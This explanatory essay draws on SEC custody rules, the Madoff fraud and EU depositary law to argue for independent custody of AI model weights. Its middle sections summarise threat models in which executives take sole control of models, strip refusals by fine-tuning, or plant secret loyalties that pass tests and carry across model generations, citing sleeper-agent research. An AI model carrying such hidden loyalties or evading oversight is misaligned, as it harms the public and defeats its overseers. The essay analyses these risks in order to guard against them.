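# Independent custody of AI model weights: lessons from the SEC custody rule, Madoff and FTX

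## What a custodian does, and the access problem at AI laboratories

In finance, custody means keeping assets safe for the people who own them. The custodian, usually a bank or brokerage firm, holds shares, bonds and cash for its customers, moves them on instruction and reports on what it holds. In the United States, custody is also meant to stop investment advisers, who manage investments for clients, from taking their clients' money. Advisers often have wide authority to trade with that money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, therefore requires any adviser who could also take possession of it to keep it with a "qualified custodian", meaning a bank, a broker-dealer or another regulated institution.

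A comparable problem has appeared with AI models, a newer kind of asset. A few companies develop the most capable ones, and each normally holds the files that make up its own models. Their executives decide what the models are for and may also be able to decide who, including themselves, can access the files.

### Deciding and taking

Suppose a retired teacher has $400,000 in savings and hires an adviser to invest it. A bank holds the money in an account under her name, and she signs an agreement that lets the adviser trade in that account as he thinks best. On Monday he tells the bank to sell $50,000 of one company's shares and put the proceeds into bonds. The bank carries out the order without asking whether it is wise. On Tuesday he tells the bank to send $50,000 to his own account. The bank refuses because the agreement only lets him trade. Monday's order changed the mix of the teacher's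 assets but left her with about $400,000. Tuesday's transfer would have left her with about $350,000.

Now suppose she goes abroad for a year and lets the adviser sign cheques on the account so that he can pay her bills. The bank still holds every dollar, but a cheque he writes to himself looks to the bank much like one he writes to her plumber, and it will probably clear. The adviser now has custody under the definition in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on custody, which covers advisers who hold client assets or have authority to obtain possession of them. That authority includes the power to sign cheques or withdraw money, but not the authority to trade.

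Because the adviser now has custody, an independent accountant conducts a surprise examination once a year, at a time the adviser does not choose. The accountant contacts some or all of the adviser's clients and compares what they believe they own with the adviser's records. The bank also sends a statement directly to the teacher at least every quarter.

The teacher pays the adviser for his judgement, and nobody can write down in advance what good judgement will require. A bad trade often looks like a good one until months later, so an outsider can do little to police the adviser's decisions. Taking the client's money is much easier to recognise, often from the instruction itself, because it sends the money somewhere it has no reason to go. A client can therefore give an adviser nearly unlimited power to decide and almost no power to take, and lose very little of what she hired him for. The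 SEC's proposal of 1 October 2026 draws a similar line. According to the National Law Review's *United States* notice, the proposal's exception for "authorized discretionary trading" would depend on an adviser's authority to transfer client assets.

The arrangement does not protect against an adviser's poor judgment, and it shifts some trust to the bank, whose own staff could steal. But a thief who could once act alone now usually needs a second firm to conspire with him or fail in its duties.

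### Four losses

In 2023 the SEC proposed widening its custody rule, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The proposal, as quoted by the accounting firm KPMG, described the rule's core purpose as protecting client assets from "loss, misuse, theft, or misappropriation" by the adviser, and from the adviser's insolvency. In practice custody guards against four kinds of loss, and the teacher's account can illustrate each.

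An adviser's theft can look like a routine order. A custodian guards against this by not answering to the adviser and by checking that each instruction is properly authorised.

False records allow a theft to go unnoticed. If the adviser has taken $150,000 and the teacher sees only the statements his office sends, he can keep reporting a balance of $400,000. She has no reason to complain until she asks for more than remains. The bank's statement shows her the real balance if she reads it, and the accountant's letter gives clients who do not read theirs a second chance to learn of the theft.

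Commingling means mixing client assets with the holder's own, and it can do harm before anyone has stolen anything. Suppose an adviser keeps the money of ten clients, $400,000 each, in one account with $1 million of his own. The account should hold $5 million but holds only $4.2 million. The missing $800,000 could be his, which would leave every client whole, or theirs, which would mean each has lost up to $80,000. If nobody kept the shares apart, there may be no true answer. The remedy is segregation, which means keeping client assets apart from the holder's own, both in the records and in fact. A qualified custodian does this with a separate account for each client or an account that contains only client assets.

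When a firm becomes insolvent, that bookkeeping question becomes a legal one, because creditors divide what the firm owned. Assets that plainly belong to clients should be excluded, but client assets that the firm mixed with its own may not be. In *Office Hours with Gary Gensler*, a public SEC video about crypto companies, the then chair warned that when such firms fail, investors' assets have often disappeared or become the failed company's property, leaving the investor "stuck in line at the bankruptcy court". Clients may then recover only part of what they handed over, even if everyone at the firm was honest.

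### What model weights are

A modern AI model is a very large calculation. Computers convert text into numbers, multiply and add those numbers many times, and convert the result into a reply. The numbers they multiply by are the model weights. Training sets the weights by running the calculation over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to improve the output, so engineers do not choose them one by one. The model consists of the weights and the code that runs them.

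Model weights are an unusual kind of property. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an accountant who checked only that they still existed would not detect the theft.

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests. Others are in the software around the model, including filters that block certain requests and logs that let staff review who asked for what. Anyone who runs a copy of the model on separate machines leaves the software safeguards behind, and further training can remove the refusals. With both gone, the model will help with whatever its user asks.

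### Four kinds of access

There is no settled vocabulary for access to weights. For custody, it helps to distinguish between copying the weights, running the model, altering it, and changing who may do these things.

Copying the weights is the closest to ordinary theft. Once a copy leaves the laboratory, its holder can run or alter it without the laboratory's knowledge, and the laboratory has no reliable way to recover it.

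Running the model means sending it requests and receiving answers. Millions of customers can already do this without access to the weights. The danger depends on which model it is, whether its filters are on, whether anyone keeps and reads the logs, and how much computing power is available. Permission to run the model can mean holding one conversation or running a hundred thousand copies through the night, which is closer to having a workforce.

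Altering the model usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Laboratories do it routinely to fix faults and add skills. It can also train a model to stop refusing requests or to favour somebody.

The last kind of access is control over the list of who has access. Each decision that lets a person or program copy, run or alter a model is an access grant, and some person or group at a laboratory can make these grants. The equivalent at the teacher's bank is the record of who may sign on her account. Someone who can add names to that record doesn't need to forge a cheque, and someone who can remove names can make himself the only signatory. Similarly, an executive who controls a laboratory's list can give himself any of the other three kinds of access and take them away from colleagues who might have noticed.

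### Why executives are the worry

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines what a very small group could do with powers like these. It argues that even a dictator depends on other people, because soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and employees can go to the press. AI systems able to do those people's work would remove this dependence. A leader could then attempt to seize a state with few or no human supporters, and Forethought thinks this is possible even in established democracies.

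Part of the danger comes from AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, mainly in armies and governments. Two other parts directly concern AI laboratories.

The first of these is exclusive access. Few organisations can build frontier models, and Forethought expects that rising costs, or a government decision to centralise the work, could leave fewer still. Once AI can do AI research itself, the leading project may pull away from its rivals. Its chief executive could then demand sole use of the newest system, citing security or productivity. Either reason might be sincere, which would make the demand harder for a board to resist. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the brain. One person who controlled them all could put immense labour into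 hacking, weapons design or political strategy, with no human staff to blow the whistle.

The other is secret loyalty, in which a model behaves normally and passes its tests but serves one person's interests at a critical moment. Forethought describes how a chief executive might create such a loyalty by replacing his researchers with AI systems that obey him and ordering them to build it into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into its successor, until one of them is running military equipment. In one invented scenario, the head of a government AI project does this because he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and he ends up with combat robots around the White House.

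Either danger can lead to the other. Sole use of a model that excels at AI research would help an executive plant a loyalty that nobody else could detect, and a model with such a loyalty could work badly for everyone except him. The executive needs permission to run and alter the model, and control of the access list to keep other people from inspecting the model.

Forethought therefore recommends that security at a laboratory should hold even against its most senior executives. Security usually keeps outsiders out, while management gives the orders. But a chief executive can ask for access without breaking in, and the engineer he asks may depend on him for a job. Forethought proposes dividing the work so that no single request is enough. Sensitive steps would need permission from several people. One team would write the document that sets out how a model should behave, another would write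 the code that turns it into training data, and a third would do the training. Staff who need a safeguard-free model for a test would get one case by case, and perhaps delete it afterwards. Forethought concedes that two people could still conspire, that many of these measures would slow research, and that detailed logs could end up as evidence against the company in court.

These dangers are quite speculative. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the scenarios are illustrations. All the dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems available when Forethought's report came out in April 2025, and Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement over whether and when such AI will arrive. Secret loyalties would also have to reach armies or governments to cause the most harm. Forethought warns that detecting them could be "very difficult", especially where a laboratory has a large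 technical lead over its overseers. The direct evidence consists of proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that researchers built to hide their goals until they had a chance to act on them. They show that concealment is possible in principle, but not that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of retraining and a military audit.

Harms short of a coup can also justify a check on executives. A laboratory head who secretly used a model without safeguards to break into a rival's network, or lent one to a political ally, would do serious harm with far weaker AI than a coup would require. The case for a check rests on a premise long accepted in finance, that authority over something valuable tempts some of the people who have it.

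### Who could hold the list

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its programme's protections on the way to seizing power. It replies that some protections, such as the terms of a contract with a government, cannot be undone by any one party, that removing others would provoke resistance, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when the way is clear. The last reply is reasonable, but it applies least to determined usurpers, who worry us most.

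In finance, this weakness is called self-custody, meaning that the party that manages an asset also holds it. A laboratory can place strict controls on its staff, but whoever runs the laboratory can change them. The teacher's bank is useful because the adviser cannot fire its employees.

A laboratory's equivalent of the bank would be a weights custodian, an outside body with a legal mandate to hold the laboratory's weights or the keys to them. Such a body is hypothetical, and no law appears to require one. The comparison with finance is also imperfect. The teacher owns her savings and will complain if they vanish, but a laboratory owns its weights, and the people at risk are the public, who receive no statements. Laboratory researchers also use the weights all day, whereas the adviser can do his job without ever handling a share certificate.

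Forethought strongly advises against leaving any dangerous capability in the hands of one actor, and warns that gathering AI development into a single project would raise the risk of a coup. A custodian that could run the models it held would itself be such an actor. The bank in the example avoids this problem because it holds the assets but has no say over the investing. A weights custodian would need a similar limit, with the power to refuse an access grant but not to use one. The question is whether such a custodian could stop a laboratory's executives from changing the access list on their own, and so end their control over who copies, runs and alters the model.

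## The first custody rules and the room they left for self-custody, 1940 to 2008

In 1940 Congress passed separate laws for two kinds of business that manage other people's investments. The Investment Company Act covers funds, which pool money from many investors and buy securities with it. The Investment Advisers Act covers advisers like the teacher's. Only the Investment Company Act contained a custody requirement, and advisers had no custody rule until 1962.

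Section 17(f)(1) of the Investment Company Act of 1940 lets a fund place its securities with a bank, with a member firm of a national stock exchange, or in its own custody. Congress allowed self-custody only under rules that the SEC would write "for the protection of investors", and the SEC issued them in 1941 as Rule 17f-2. The lawyer Susan Gault-Brown (2023) points out in *Responding to the SEC Staff on the Custody of Digital Assets* that nearly all securities at the time were paper certificates, and that owning them normally meant physically possessing them.

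### Two people at the vault

The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Custody of investments by registered management investment company*, opens by defining custody according to who can take the securities out. A fund that keeps its certificates in a bank's vault still legally holds them itself if its directors, officers, employees or agents can withdraw them "upon their mere receipt", which means by signing for them. The bank then stores the certificates securely but does not stop the fund's own staff from taking them. By the same reasoning, the teacher's adviser had custody of her money once he could sign her cheques, although the bank still held it.

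A fund that chooses self-custody must still deposit its securities with a bank or a similar supervised company and keep them physically separate from everyone else's. It may withdraw them only for ordinary reasons, such as to sell them, exchange them, or pledge them for a loan that the board has approved.

The fund's board must pass a resolution naming at most five people who may have access, all of them officers or responsible employees. Two of them must go in together, and at least one must be an officer, so even the fund's president cannot enter alone.

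Each person who deposits or withdraws securities signs a form recording the date and time, the securities and their amount, the reason, and the name of anyone else who received them. The fund must promptly send the form to an officer or director chosen by the board who is not on the access list. The forms carry serial numbers, so a missing form leaves a gap. The fund must keep the forms for at least a year.

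An independent accountant examines the securities at least three times each financial year and chooses the dates of at least two of those visits without warning the fund. According to Gault-Brown, SEC guidance from December 1941 generally requires the accountant to inspect the actual certificates. Two people from the list or a member of the bank's staff must accompany the accountant. After each visit, the SEC receives a certificate describing what the accountant examined.

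Most of these conditions, including the joint visits, the forms and the surprise counts, protect against people at the fund who have a right to enter the vault. The bank's walls and guards already protect against burglars. Only the board can add a name to the list. An executive who wants to steal a certificate needs a second listed person with him and must give a false reason on a numbered form that goes to a colleague who is not on the list. He must also replace the certificate before an accountant arrives unannounced to count the holdings.

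The protection is weaker against an executive who dominates the board, because the board chooses who is on the list. The two people also do not have to be independent of each other, so a chief executive and an assistant whose job depends on him would satisfy the rule if the board had named them both. The accountants' count partly makes up for this, because they would find a stolen certificate missing no matter who had agreed to the theft. A count would not reveal that model weights had been copied, but the joint visit and the signed form would still be useful.

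Rule 17f-2 remains in force, although few securities are now pieces of paper. The law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Staff No-Action Letter Permits Funds to Self-Custody Certain Loan Interests* describes a January 2021 case in which SEC staff let a fund hold its own interests in loans without strictly complying with the rule. For most securities, custody has moved to depositories, central institutions that record changes of ownership in their books so that nobody has to deliver a certificate. Congress opened the way for funds to use them in 1970, after paperwork had overwhelmed the securities industry. An officer who once had to walk into a vault could now move the same shares by sending an instruction. The SEC's current depository rule, Rule 17f-4, dates from 2003. According to Gault-Brown, it requires a fund that deals directly with a depository to have internal controls reasonably designed to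 prevent unauthorised instructions from its officers.

### Advisers nobody could inspect

The bill that became the Investment Advisers Act originally gave the SEC broad powers to inspect advisers. Congress removed them after advisers objected that inspections would expose their clients' confidential information. At the end of 1943, 128 of the 718 registered advisers stated that they held clients' assets or would agree to do so. The SEC (1945) told Congress that it could not check whether those statements were true or whether the assets were still there, and cited two embezzlements as evidence.

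Albert Atkinson, an adviser in Cleveland, told an SEC official that he had five or six clients, held none of their assets and kept no records except a cheque book. The SEC had no power to inspect his advisory business and closed the matter. New evidence led it to look again, and after his death in 1942 its investigators found that he had taken on about 150 clients in ten years. The roughly 80 clients who gave statements had entrusted him with about $1.7 million and received back $1.1 million. Shortly before he died, he had sent them accounts showing that they still had about $1.5 million with him, but the investigators found about $25,000. Much of what the investigators learned came from cancelled cheques and stubs found by chance behind the panelling of his office.

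Robert Boltz of Philadelphia sold his clients' securities almost as soon as he received them and then invented trades that showed a profit. About 180 clients had given him some $1.5 million. His fraud came to light days before the Advisers Act took effect, and the official who collected what was left expected to return less than 6 per cent of their money.

Both men had excellent reputations, and both wrote the statements that reassured their clients. No bank or broker sent those clients a separate statement of what they owned. The SEC asked for a requirement that advisers keep books and for the power to inspect them, but it did not ask for compulsory outside custodians. Congress did not let it inspect advisers or make rules against fraud until 1960.

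### The surprise examination of 1962

The SEC used its new authority to adopt Rule 206(4)-2, the advisers' custody rule, in February 1962. According to the SEC's later summary (2002), an adviser with custody had to keep clients' cash in bank accounts that contained only client money, and keep their securities separate, identified by client and in a reasonably safe place. The adviser also had to tell each client where and how the assets were kept, send every client a quarterly statement, and undergo a surprise examination of all the assets at least once a year.

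Funds that kept their own securities faced much stricter conditions than advisers, who did not have to use a bank's vault, bring a second person when they opened the safe, or record their visits. The SEC's original standard for storage was "some place reasonably free from risk of destruction or other loss", as quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *Regulation of Custodial Practices Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2020). A locked cabinet in the adviser's own office could meet that standard. The rule also exempted advisers who were registered broker-dealers and met the capital requirements for brokers.

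The main independent check was therefore the accountant's annual visit. An adviser who took the teacher's money a week after one visit might have had most of a year before the next, and in the meantime her only regular statements came from him. When the SEC reviewed the rule in 2002, it concluded that these visits had "limited deterrent effect" on advisers determined to steal. It cited several who had sent clients false statements, including Steven Wymer, who had testified to a congressional subcommittee that he could misuse his clients' assets only because their custodians sent the account statements to him alone. He gave the clients made-up statements instead.

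Wymer's clients had real custodians but never received the custodians' reports. The accountant's visit was expensive, at about $8,000 a year for each adviser by the SEC's estimate, and many advisers had found ways to avoid it. SEC staff had issued around 90 letters explaining how the rule applied to particular arrangements, some of which let an adviser skip the examination if it met other conditions.

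### Relying on the custodian's statement

In September 2003 the SEC rewrote the rule and put the definition of custody that covers the teacher's adviser into its text (SEC, 2003). It also introduced the term "qualified custodian", which included futures brokers and certain foreign institutions as well as banks and broker-dealers. Advisers could no longer keep certificates in the office, and the custodian had to keep client assets segregated.

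The larger change was that an adviser no longer had to send his own client statements or undergo the surprise examination if he reasonably believed that the custodian was sending each client a statement at least every quarter. The SEC had proposed monthly statements but accepted quarterly ones after firms objected to the cost. An adviser who did not want a custodian to know who his clients were could still send his own statements and undergo the annual surprise examination, but an accountant who found a material discrepancy now had to notify the SEC within one business day.

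The SEC had sensible reasons to think this was enough. A client who received quarterly statements from the institution holding her money could spot a strange withdrawal months before an accountant would, and she knew better than the accountant whether she had asked for it. Regulators already examined banks and brokers and required them to carry insurance against theft by their staff. Proskauer adds that an adviser had reason to fear even one attentive client, whose complaint could expose him. Most advisers with custody already used outside institutions. The SEC received 49 comment letters and reported strong support.

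The SEC also estimated that the new arrangement would cut the time advisers spent on statements and examinations from about 1.2 million hours a year to about 72,000, and accountants' fees from nearly $6 million to less than $1 million. It expected that only 36 advisers would still need the surprise examination for all their clients, and that another 675 would need it for about 1 per cent of theirs.

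### When the custodian belongs to the adviser

These protections depended on the custodian being independent of the adviser, which the 2003 rule did not require. The SEC stated that an adviser that was also a bank or broker-dealer could hold its own clients' assets, and that any adviser could use an affiliate, a company under common ownership or control, if the affiliate was a qualified custodian. In either case, quarterly statements from the custodian removed the requirement for a surprise examination, just as they did when the custodian was unrelated to the adviser. The rule did not require an accountant's report on the custodian's controls.

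The SEC did require independence elsewhere in the same rule. A client who did not want to receive statements could name a representative to receive them instead. That person could not control the adviser, be under the adviser's control or share an owner with the adviser, and could not have had a material business relationship with the adviser in the previous two years. The rule did not require the same independence of the firm that wrote the statements. The SEC also noted that an adviser might have custody if an affiliate held client assets and the adviser's staff had access to them through it. Yet if the affiliate was a bank or a broker, keeping the assets there satisfied the rule.

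Suppose the teacher's adviser owns the brokerage that holds her $400,000, and he takes $150,000 of it. On his orders, the brokerage sends her a statement that still shows the full balance. The statement is false, but it comes from a qualified custodian, in her name and on time. She has no other record to compare it with, and the advisers' rule does not require an accountant to visit.

Bank and broker regulators still had their own examinations and rules. For example, if a brokerage's auditor found serious weaknesses in its safeguards for securities, the brokerage had to notify the SEC within 24 hours. These checks could catch a theft, but none gave the client a second firm's record of what she owned.

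The SEC estimated that 156 of the 867 advisers who reported having custody in 2002, or 18 per cent, were banks or broker-dealers that would hold their own clients' assets. The estimate left out advisers who used an affiliated custodian. For banks, and for other advisers who used an affiliated custodian, the 2003 amendments removed an examination that the 1962 rule had required. The change mattered less for the 123 broker-dealers among the 156, because the 1962 rule had already exempted brokers that met the capital requirements.

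A fund that could sign out its own securities now needed two people at the vault and three visits from an accountant every year, but the advisers' rule required neither when an adviser owned the custodian. In May 2009, five months after Bernard Madoff's arrest, the SEC (2009) proposed requiring an independent accountant's report on such custodians.

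## How Madoff held his clients' assets himself, 2008

On 11 December 2008 federal agents arrested Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, for running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. His New York firm had a real business trading shares with other brokers. It also managed money for clients, most of whom had signed up for the same investment strategy. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2009) against Frank DiPascali, the employee who ran the fraud day to day, none of the trades under that strategy took place.

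Madoff's firm registered as a broker-dealer in 1960 but did not register as an adviser until September 2006, after an SEC inquiry. As a registered broker, it could hold its own clients' assets under the 2003 custody rule, and because it sent them statements, it was exempt from the surprise examination.

### One firm and all the records

When an independent adviser buys shares for a client, several firms record the purchase. One broker confirms it, another records the sale, a bank takes the shares into custody, and the depository moves them between the firms' accounts. An adviser who invents a purchase has to explain why nobody else has a record of it. Madoff's firm gave the advice, claimed to carry out the trades and claimed to hold the shares, so its clients had no other firm's records to compare with its own.

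If the teacher had sent Madoff her $400,000, it would have gone into the "703 Account" at JPMorgan Chase, together with everyone else's money. The brokerage's ledger did not include this account, and no money went from it to a trading account for clients. DiPascali's staff told Madoff each day how much had come in and gone out. They put spare cash into Treasury bills and similar holdings until a client asked for a withdrawal, or until the brokerage or Madoff needed money.

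Several times a year Madoff told DiPascali that he wanted to get into the market. DiPascali then picked 35 to 50 large American companies, looked up their recent share prices, and recorded purchases at favourable ones, often near the low. He added invented options, contracts that supposedly limited the losses if prices fell. Some weeks later he recorded a sale in the same way, choosing a date and price that gave the profit Madoff wanted. In the later years this profit averaged about 1 per cent a month.

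A computer divided each imaginary trade among the accounts in proportion to their size and printed the confirmations and statements. After a typical month the teacher would have received several dozen trade confirmations and a statement showing a balance of about $404,000. If she had asked for $10,000 back, the firm would have paid her from the 703 Account.

The invented trades still had to match public information, because clients could look up share prices. There was no counterparty to object to an impossible price, so Madoff's staff checked that each price fell within the share's range for that day. After two publications questioned his steady returns in May 2001, he told DiPascali to include an occasional loss.

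### Different papers for different visitors

Madoff's firm had an account for its genuine business at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central securities depository in the United States. DTC's records showed how many shares the firm really held, and anyone who compared them with the clients' statements would have seen that most of the shares were missing. DiPascali therefore spent much of his time making sure that visitors had no reason to check with DTC.

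Madoff told some auditors and regulators that his firm only carried out trades and that clients kept their assets elsewhere. To support this, DiPascali's staff changed account names from, for example, "John Doe" to "European Bank for the benefit of John Doe", which suggested that any shares would be in the European bank's name. For other auditors and investors, who knew that the firm claimed to hold the assets itself, the staff forged DTC reports, copying the layout, typeface and paper. They showed one investor a report on a screen and said it was a live feed from DTC.

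The staff also had to name the firms on the other side of the trades. They gave American examiners a list of European institutions, and gave auditors working for European investors a list of American dealers, to make it less likely that either group would telephone the firms. Madoff had several thousand advisory accounts with supposed balances of more than $50 billion, but DiPascali prepared records for only 10 to 25 of them and presented these as the full list. Employees also rehearsed fake trading in case a visitor asked to watch. One entered orders on a computer linked to another in a nearby office, where a colleague played a trader in Europe.

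Madoff could forge any document that passed through his office, but he could not change the records the Depository Trust Company (DTC) would send to someone who asked it directly. Similarly, a body checking who had copied or altered a laboratory's model weights could put little trust in access logs supplied by the laboratory if its executives could edit them first.

### Balances, losses and recoveries

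Clients withdrew more than $6 billion in the last three months of 2008. In the first week of December, according to the Justice Department's criminal complaint, Madoff told a senior employee that clients had asked for about $7 billion more and that he was struggling to find the money. Only a few hundred million dollars remained. He and DiPascali had cheques worth more than $150 million prepared for family, friends and employees, but Madoff was arrested before they could send them. The SEC (2008) alleged that he told two senior employees that the advisory business was "all just one big lie".

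The sums involved differ greatly depending on what they measure:

- **Fictitious balances:** The SEC's complaint against DiPascali put investors' losses at more than $64 billion, but that figure includes profits that Madoff had invented.
- **Principal lost:** Picard, in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, says that the fraud cost customers about $20 billion. Irving Picard is the trustee whom a court appointed to liquidate the firm.
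- **Recovered by the trustee:** By 21 August 2026 Picard had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, about $15.485 billion, according to the Madoff Trustee (2026) website.
- **Paid to customers:** BakerHostetler's *17 Years of Groundbreaking Work*, by the trustee's law firm, gives a total of about $15.377 billion. This includes advances from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed brokers.
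- **Paid by the Justice Department:** A separate fund distributed $4.3 billion of forfeited assets to 40,930 victims, according to The Yeshiva World's *Madoff Victim Fund Completes Final Payout, Recoups $4.3 Billion for Swindled Investors*.

If the teacher's last statement had shown $900,000, she could have claimed only the $400,000 she had paid in. SIPC advances up to $500,000 on each accepted claim, so she would probably have got the full $400,000 back. Clients with larger claims have waited much longer. The trustee's seventeen distributions, the latest of which began in February 2026, add up to about 73 per cent of each claim.

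Madoff held no client shares that could be recovered, so much of the recovered money came from investors and funds that had made withdrawals before the collapse. One group of funds, Kingate, agreed to an $860 million settlement. JPMorgan Chase, which had held the 703 Account, agreed to pay about $543 million.

### The auditor and the compliance officer

Madoff's outside auditor, David Friehling, was the only accountant at his own firm, according to PBS (2009), and prosecutors said that Madoff paid him between $12,000 and $14,500 a month from 2004 to 2007. The SEC alleged that Friehling falsely reported that he was independent and had followed the standard procedures for checking the custody of securities. Rediff reported that he and his family had accounts with Madoff supposedly worth more than $14 million.

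The accounting profession had other accountants review auditors' work. The SEC alleged that Friehling avoided this review by telling the professional body that he did no audits. The clients knew only that an accountant had signed the report. An honest auditor could have asked DTC to confirm the firm's holdings.

Inside the firm, the chief compliance officer was Madoff's younger brother Peter, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2012) against him.

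### The examinations that never reached DTC

H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated in 2009 why the agency had missed the fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and interviewed 122 people. The SEC Office of Inspector General's August report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, found no evidence that improper connections with the Madoff family had influenced the examiners. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told the Senate that between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints that should have led it to ask whether Madoff was trading at all. One, received in 2005, was headed "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs.

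The SEC had its first good chance to catch Madoff in 1992, when it suspected that two accountants who raised money for him were running a Ponzi scheme. A court-appointed receiver demanded the investors' money, and Madoff paid back more than $300 million. The SEC made sure the accountants' customers were repaid, but it did not ask whether the money had come from Madoff's other clients. Its examiners got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC. Many of the repaid investors later opened accounts with Madoff directly.

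In 2003 and 2004 an SEC team in Washington drafted a letter asking the NASD, which then supervised brokers, for Madoff's trading data. The team did not send it because, its members later said, the data would have taken too long to review. Managers then moved the team to another project, and it never finished the examination. In 2005 an SEC team in New York, which learned of the Washington examination only when Madoff mentioned it, asked Barclays about trades he claimed to clear there. Barclays replied that his account was new and had no recent transactions. It added that a British affiliate had a relationship with a Madoff company, but nobody contacted the affiliate.

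The New York examiners also caught Madoff changing his answer about how many advisory clients he had, from none to four to "closer to 15". When they asked to visit some of the funds that invested with him, their supervisor refused, apparently because he feared a lawsuit if the funds withdrew their money.

Madoff expected his May 2006 testimony to expose him because he had given the SEC his DTC account number. According to Insurance Journal (2009), he thought it was "game over" and was astonished that nobody followed up. ABA Journal reports that he expected the SEC to call DTC the following Monday.

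For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants later compared Madoff's confirmations to one client, the investment fund Fairfield Sentry, with DTC's records for 14 large stocks on 26 January 2005. The confirmations showed 35,682,300 shares. DTC's records showed that Madoff's whole firm held 90,200, most of which probably belonged to its genuine business.

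Kotz told the Senate that the SEC would have uncovered the fraud if it had followed up its enquiries to outsiders. His consultants were more cautious. They thought a comparison with DTC's figures would have raised a serious warning, and that more work would then probably have led to the discovery. Their judgement seems fairer, because Madoff also claimed to trade in Europe, which DTC's figures would not have covered. But he would then have had to name a European institution, and the examiners could have asked it for its records too.

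The consultants noted that neither the funds that invested with Madoff nor their auditors could have obtained the detailed trading data without special legal authority. Some professional investors still stayed away because they did not believe that his strategy could produce his returns or that the options market was large enough for the trades he described. The SEC's examinations, which had missed the fraud, reassured others. Madoff told hesitant investors about them, and this helped him raise more money.

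### Banks that delegated custody back to Madoff

Many people invested with Madoff through feeder funds, which collected their money and passed it to him. Some knew only the names of the fund and its custodian bank.

HSBC's securities services company in Luxembourg was the custodian of two such funds, Herald and Primeo, but it had appointed Madoff's firm as its sub-custodian. Madoff therefore had custody of the assets he was managing, and the funds lacked the kind of protection that the teacher's bank gave her, despite what HSBC's name suggested. UBS's Luxembourg bank made a similar arrangement for another feeder fund, LuxAlpha.

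If the teacher had invested in a fund like these, she would have seen a large bank listed as custodian and an accounting firm listed as auditor. But the bank held no shares for the fund in its own vault or in its own name at DTC. It relied on reports from Madoff's firm, as did whoever calculated the value of her investment.

Custodians can properly delegate to other banks. A bank in Luxembourg will often use a local bank to hold shares in Tokyo or São Paulo, because it has no office there. The local bank normally has no say over the investments, but Madoff held the assets and also chose the investments.

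Herald sued HSBC's company in 2009 to recover the fund's securities and cash, alleging that the bank had failed in its duties as custodian. In October 2025 Luxembourg's highest court for such cases rejected the bank's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over the cash, according to Insurance Journal's *HSBC to Take $1.1 Billion Hit After Luxembourg Court Ruling in Madoff Case* (2025). HSBC set aside $1.1 billion. The bank planned a second appeal and, if it lost, would contest the amount, according to FX News Group's *HSBC provides update on Herald Fund SPC litigation relating to Madoff fraud* (2025).

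### Europe makes the bank pay

European law already required funds sold to the general public to appoint a depositary, which is a custodian that also has some duty to oversee the fund's manager. A depositary did not escape liability by passing the assets to another custodian. But it was liable only if it had failed in its duties, and countries disagreed about what those were. Some expected the depositary to return whatever was missing, while others required only that it had chosen and supervised the other custodian carefully.

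After Madoff, the European Union adopted a stricter rule in the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive of 2011, which covers hedge funds and other private funds. If shares or bonds in custody are lost, the depositary must promptly return identical ones or pay their value, unless it proves that an outside event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss and that no reasonable effort could have prevented it. This applies even if the loss occurred at a firm to which the depositary had delegated custody. The detailed regulation under the directive also covers assets that a fund appeared to own but that "never existed", as was the case with Madoff's shares.

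The directive bars a fund's manager from acting as its depositary and from delegating investment decisions to the depositary's sub-custodian. Under these rules, Madoff could not openly have both managed a fund's investments and held its assets, although he might have claimed, as he did to the SEC, that he only carried out trades.

A second directive, in 2014, extended the stricter liability to funds sold to the general public. A private fund's depositary can still sometimes transfer its liability to the sub-custodian by contract, but the 2014 directive does not allow this for funds sold to the public. Funds based outside the European Union, as many of Madoff's feeder funds were, can still fall under lighter requirements.

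The new liability gives a bank a strong reason to look for fraud. A bank that may have to replace a billion dollars of shares will want to check that they exist before it agrees to be named as the fund's custodian. Liability works well for shares because one share can replace another. A weights custodian could pay damages after someone copied a model, but the payment would not retrieve the copy. The custodian would also repeat the banks' mistake if it let the laboratory's own staff store the weights and control the list of people with access.

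### Which safeguards would have worked

The SEC tightened its custody rule a year after Madoff's arrest. The table shows the safeguards his clients had in 2008 and whether each could have exposed his fraud.

| Safeguard | Did it exist? | Would it have caught the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian independent of the adviser | No. Madoff's firm claimed to hold the assets | Yes. An independent custodian would have had no shares to report |
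| Regular statements to clients | Yes, in great quantity | No. Madoff's firm wrote them |
| Annual surprise examination | The 2003 rule did not require one where a qualified custodian sent statements | Probably, if an honest accountant had confirmed the holdings with DTC |
| Independent audit | In name only. Friehling had accounts with Madoff | Probably, if the auditor had asked DTC |
| Peer review of the auditor | Friehling avoided it | Possibly. It might have exposed the sham audits |
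| Compliance officer | Yes, Madoff's brother | Unlikely while he answered to Madoff |
| Separate accounts for client money | No. Clients' money went into the 703 Account | Only if someone outside the firm had kept or checked them |
| SEC examinations | Yes, several | Probably, if the examiners had asked DTC and pursued the answer |
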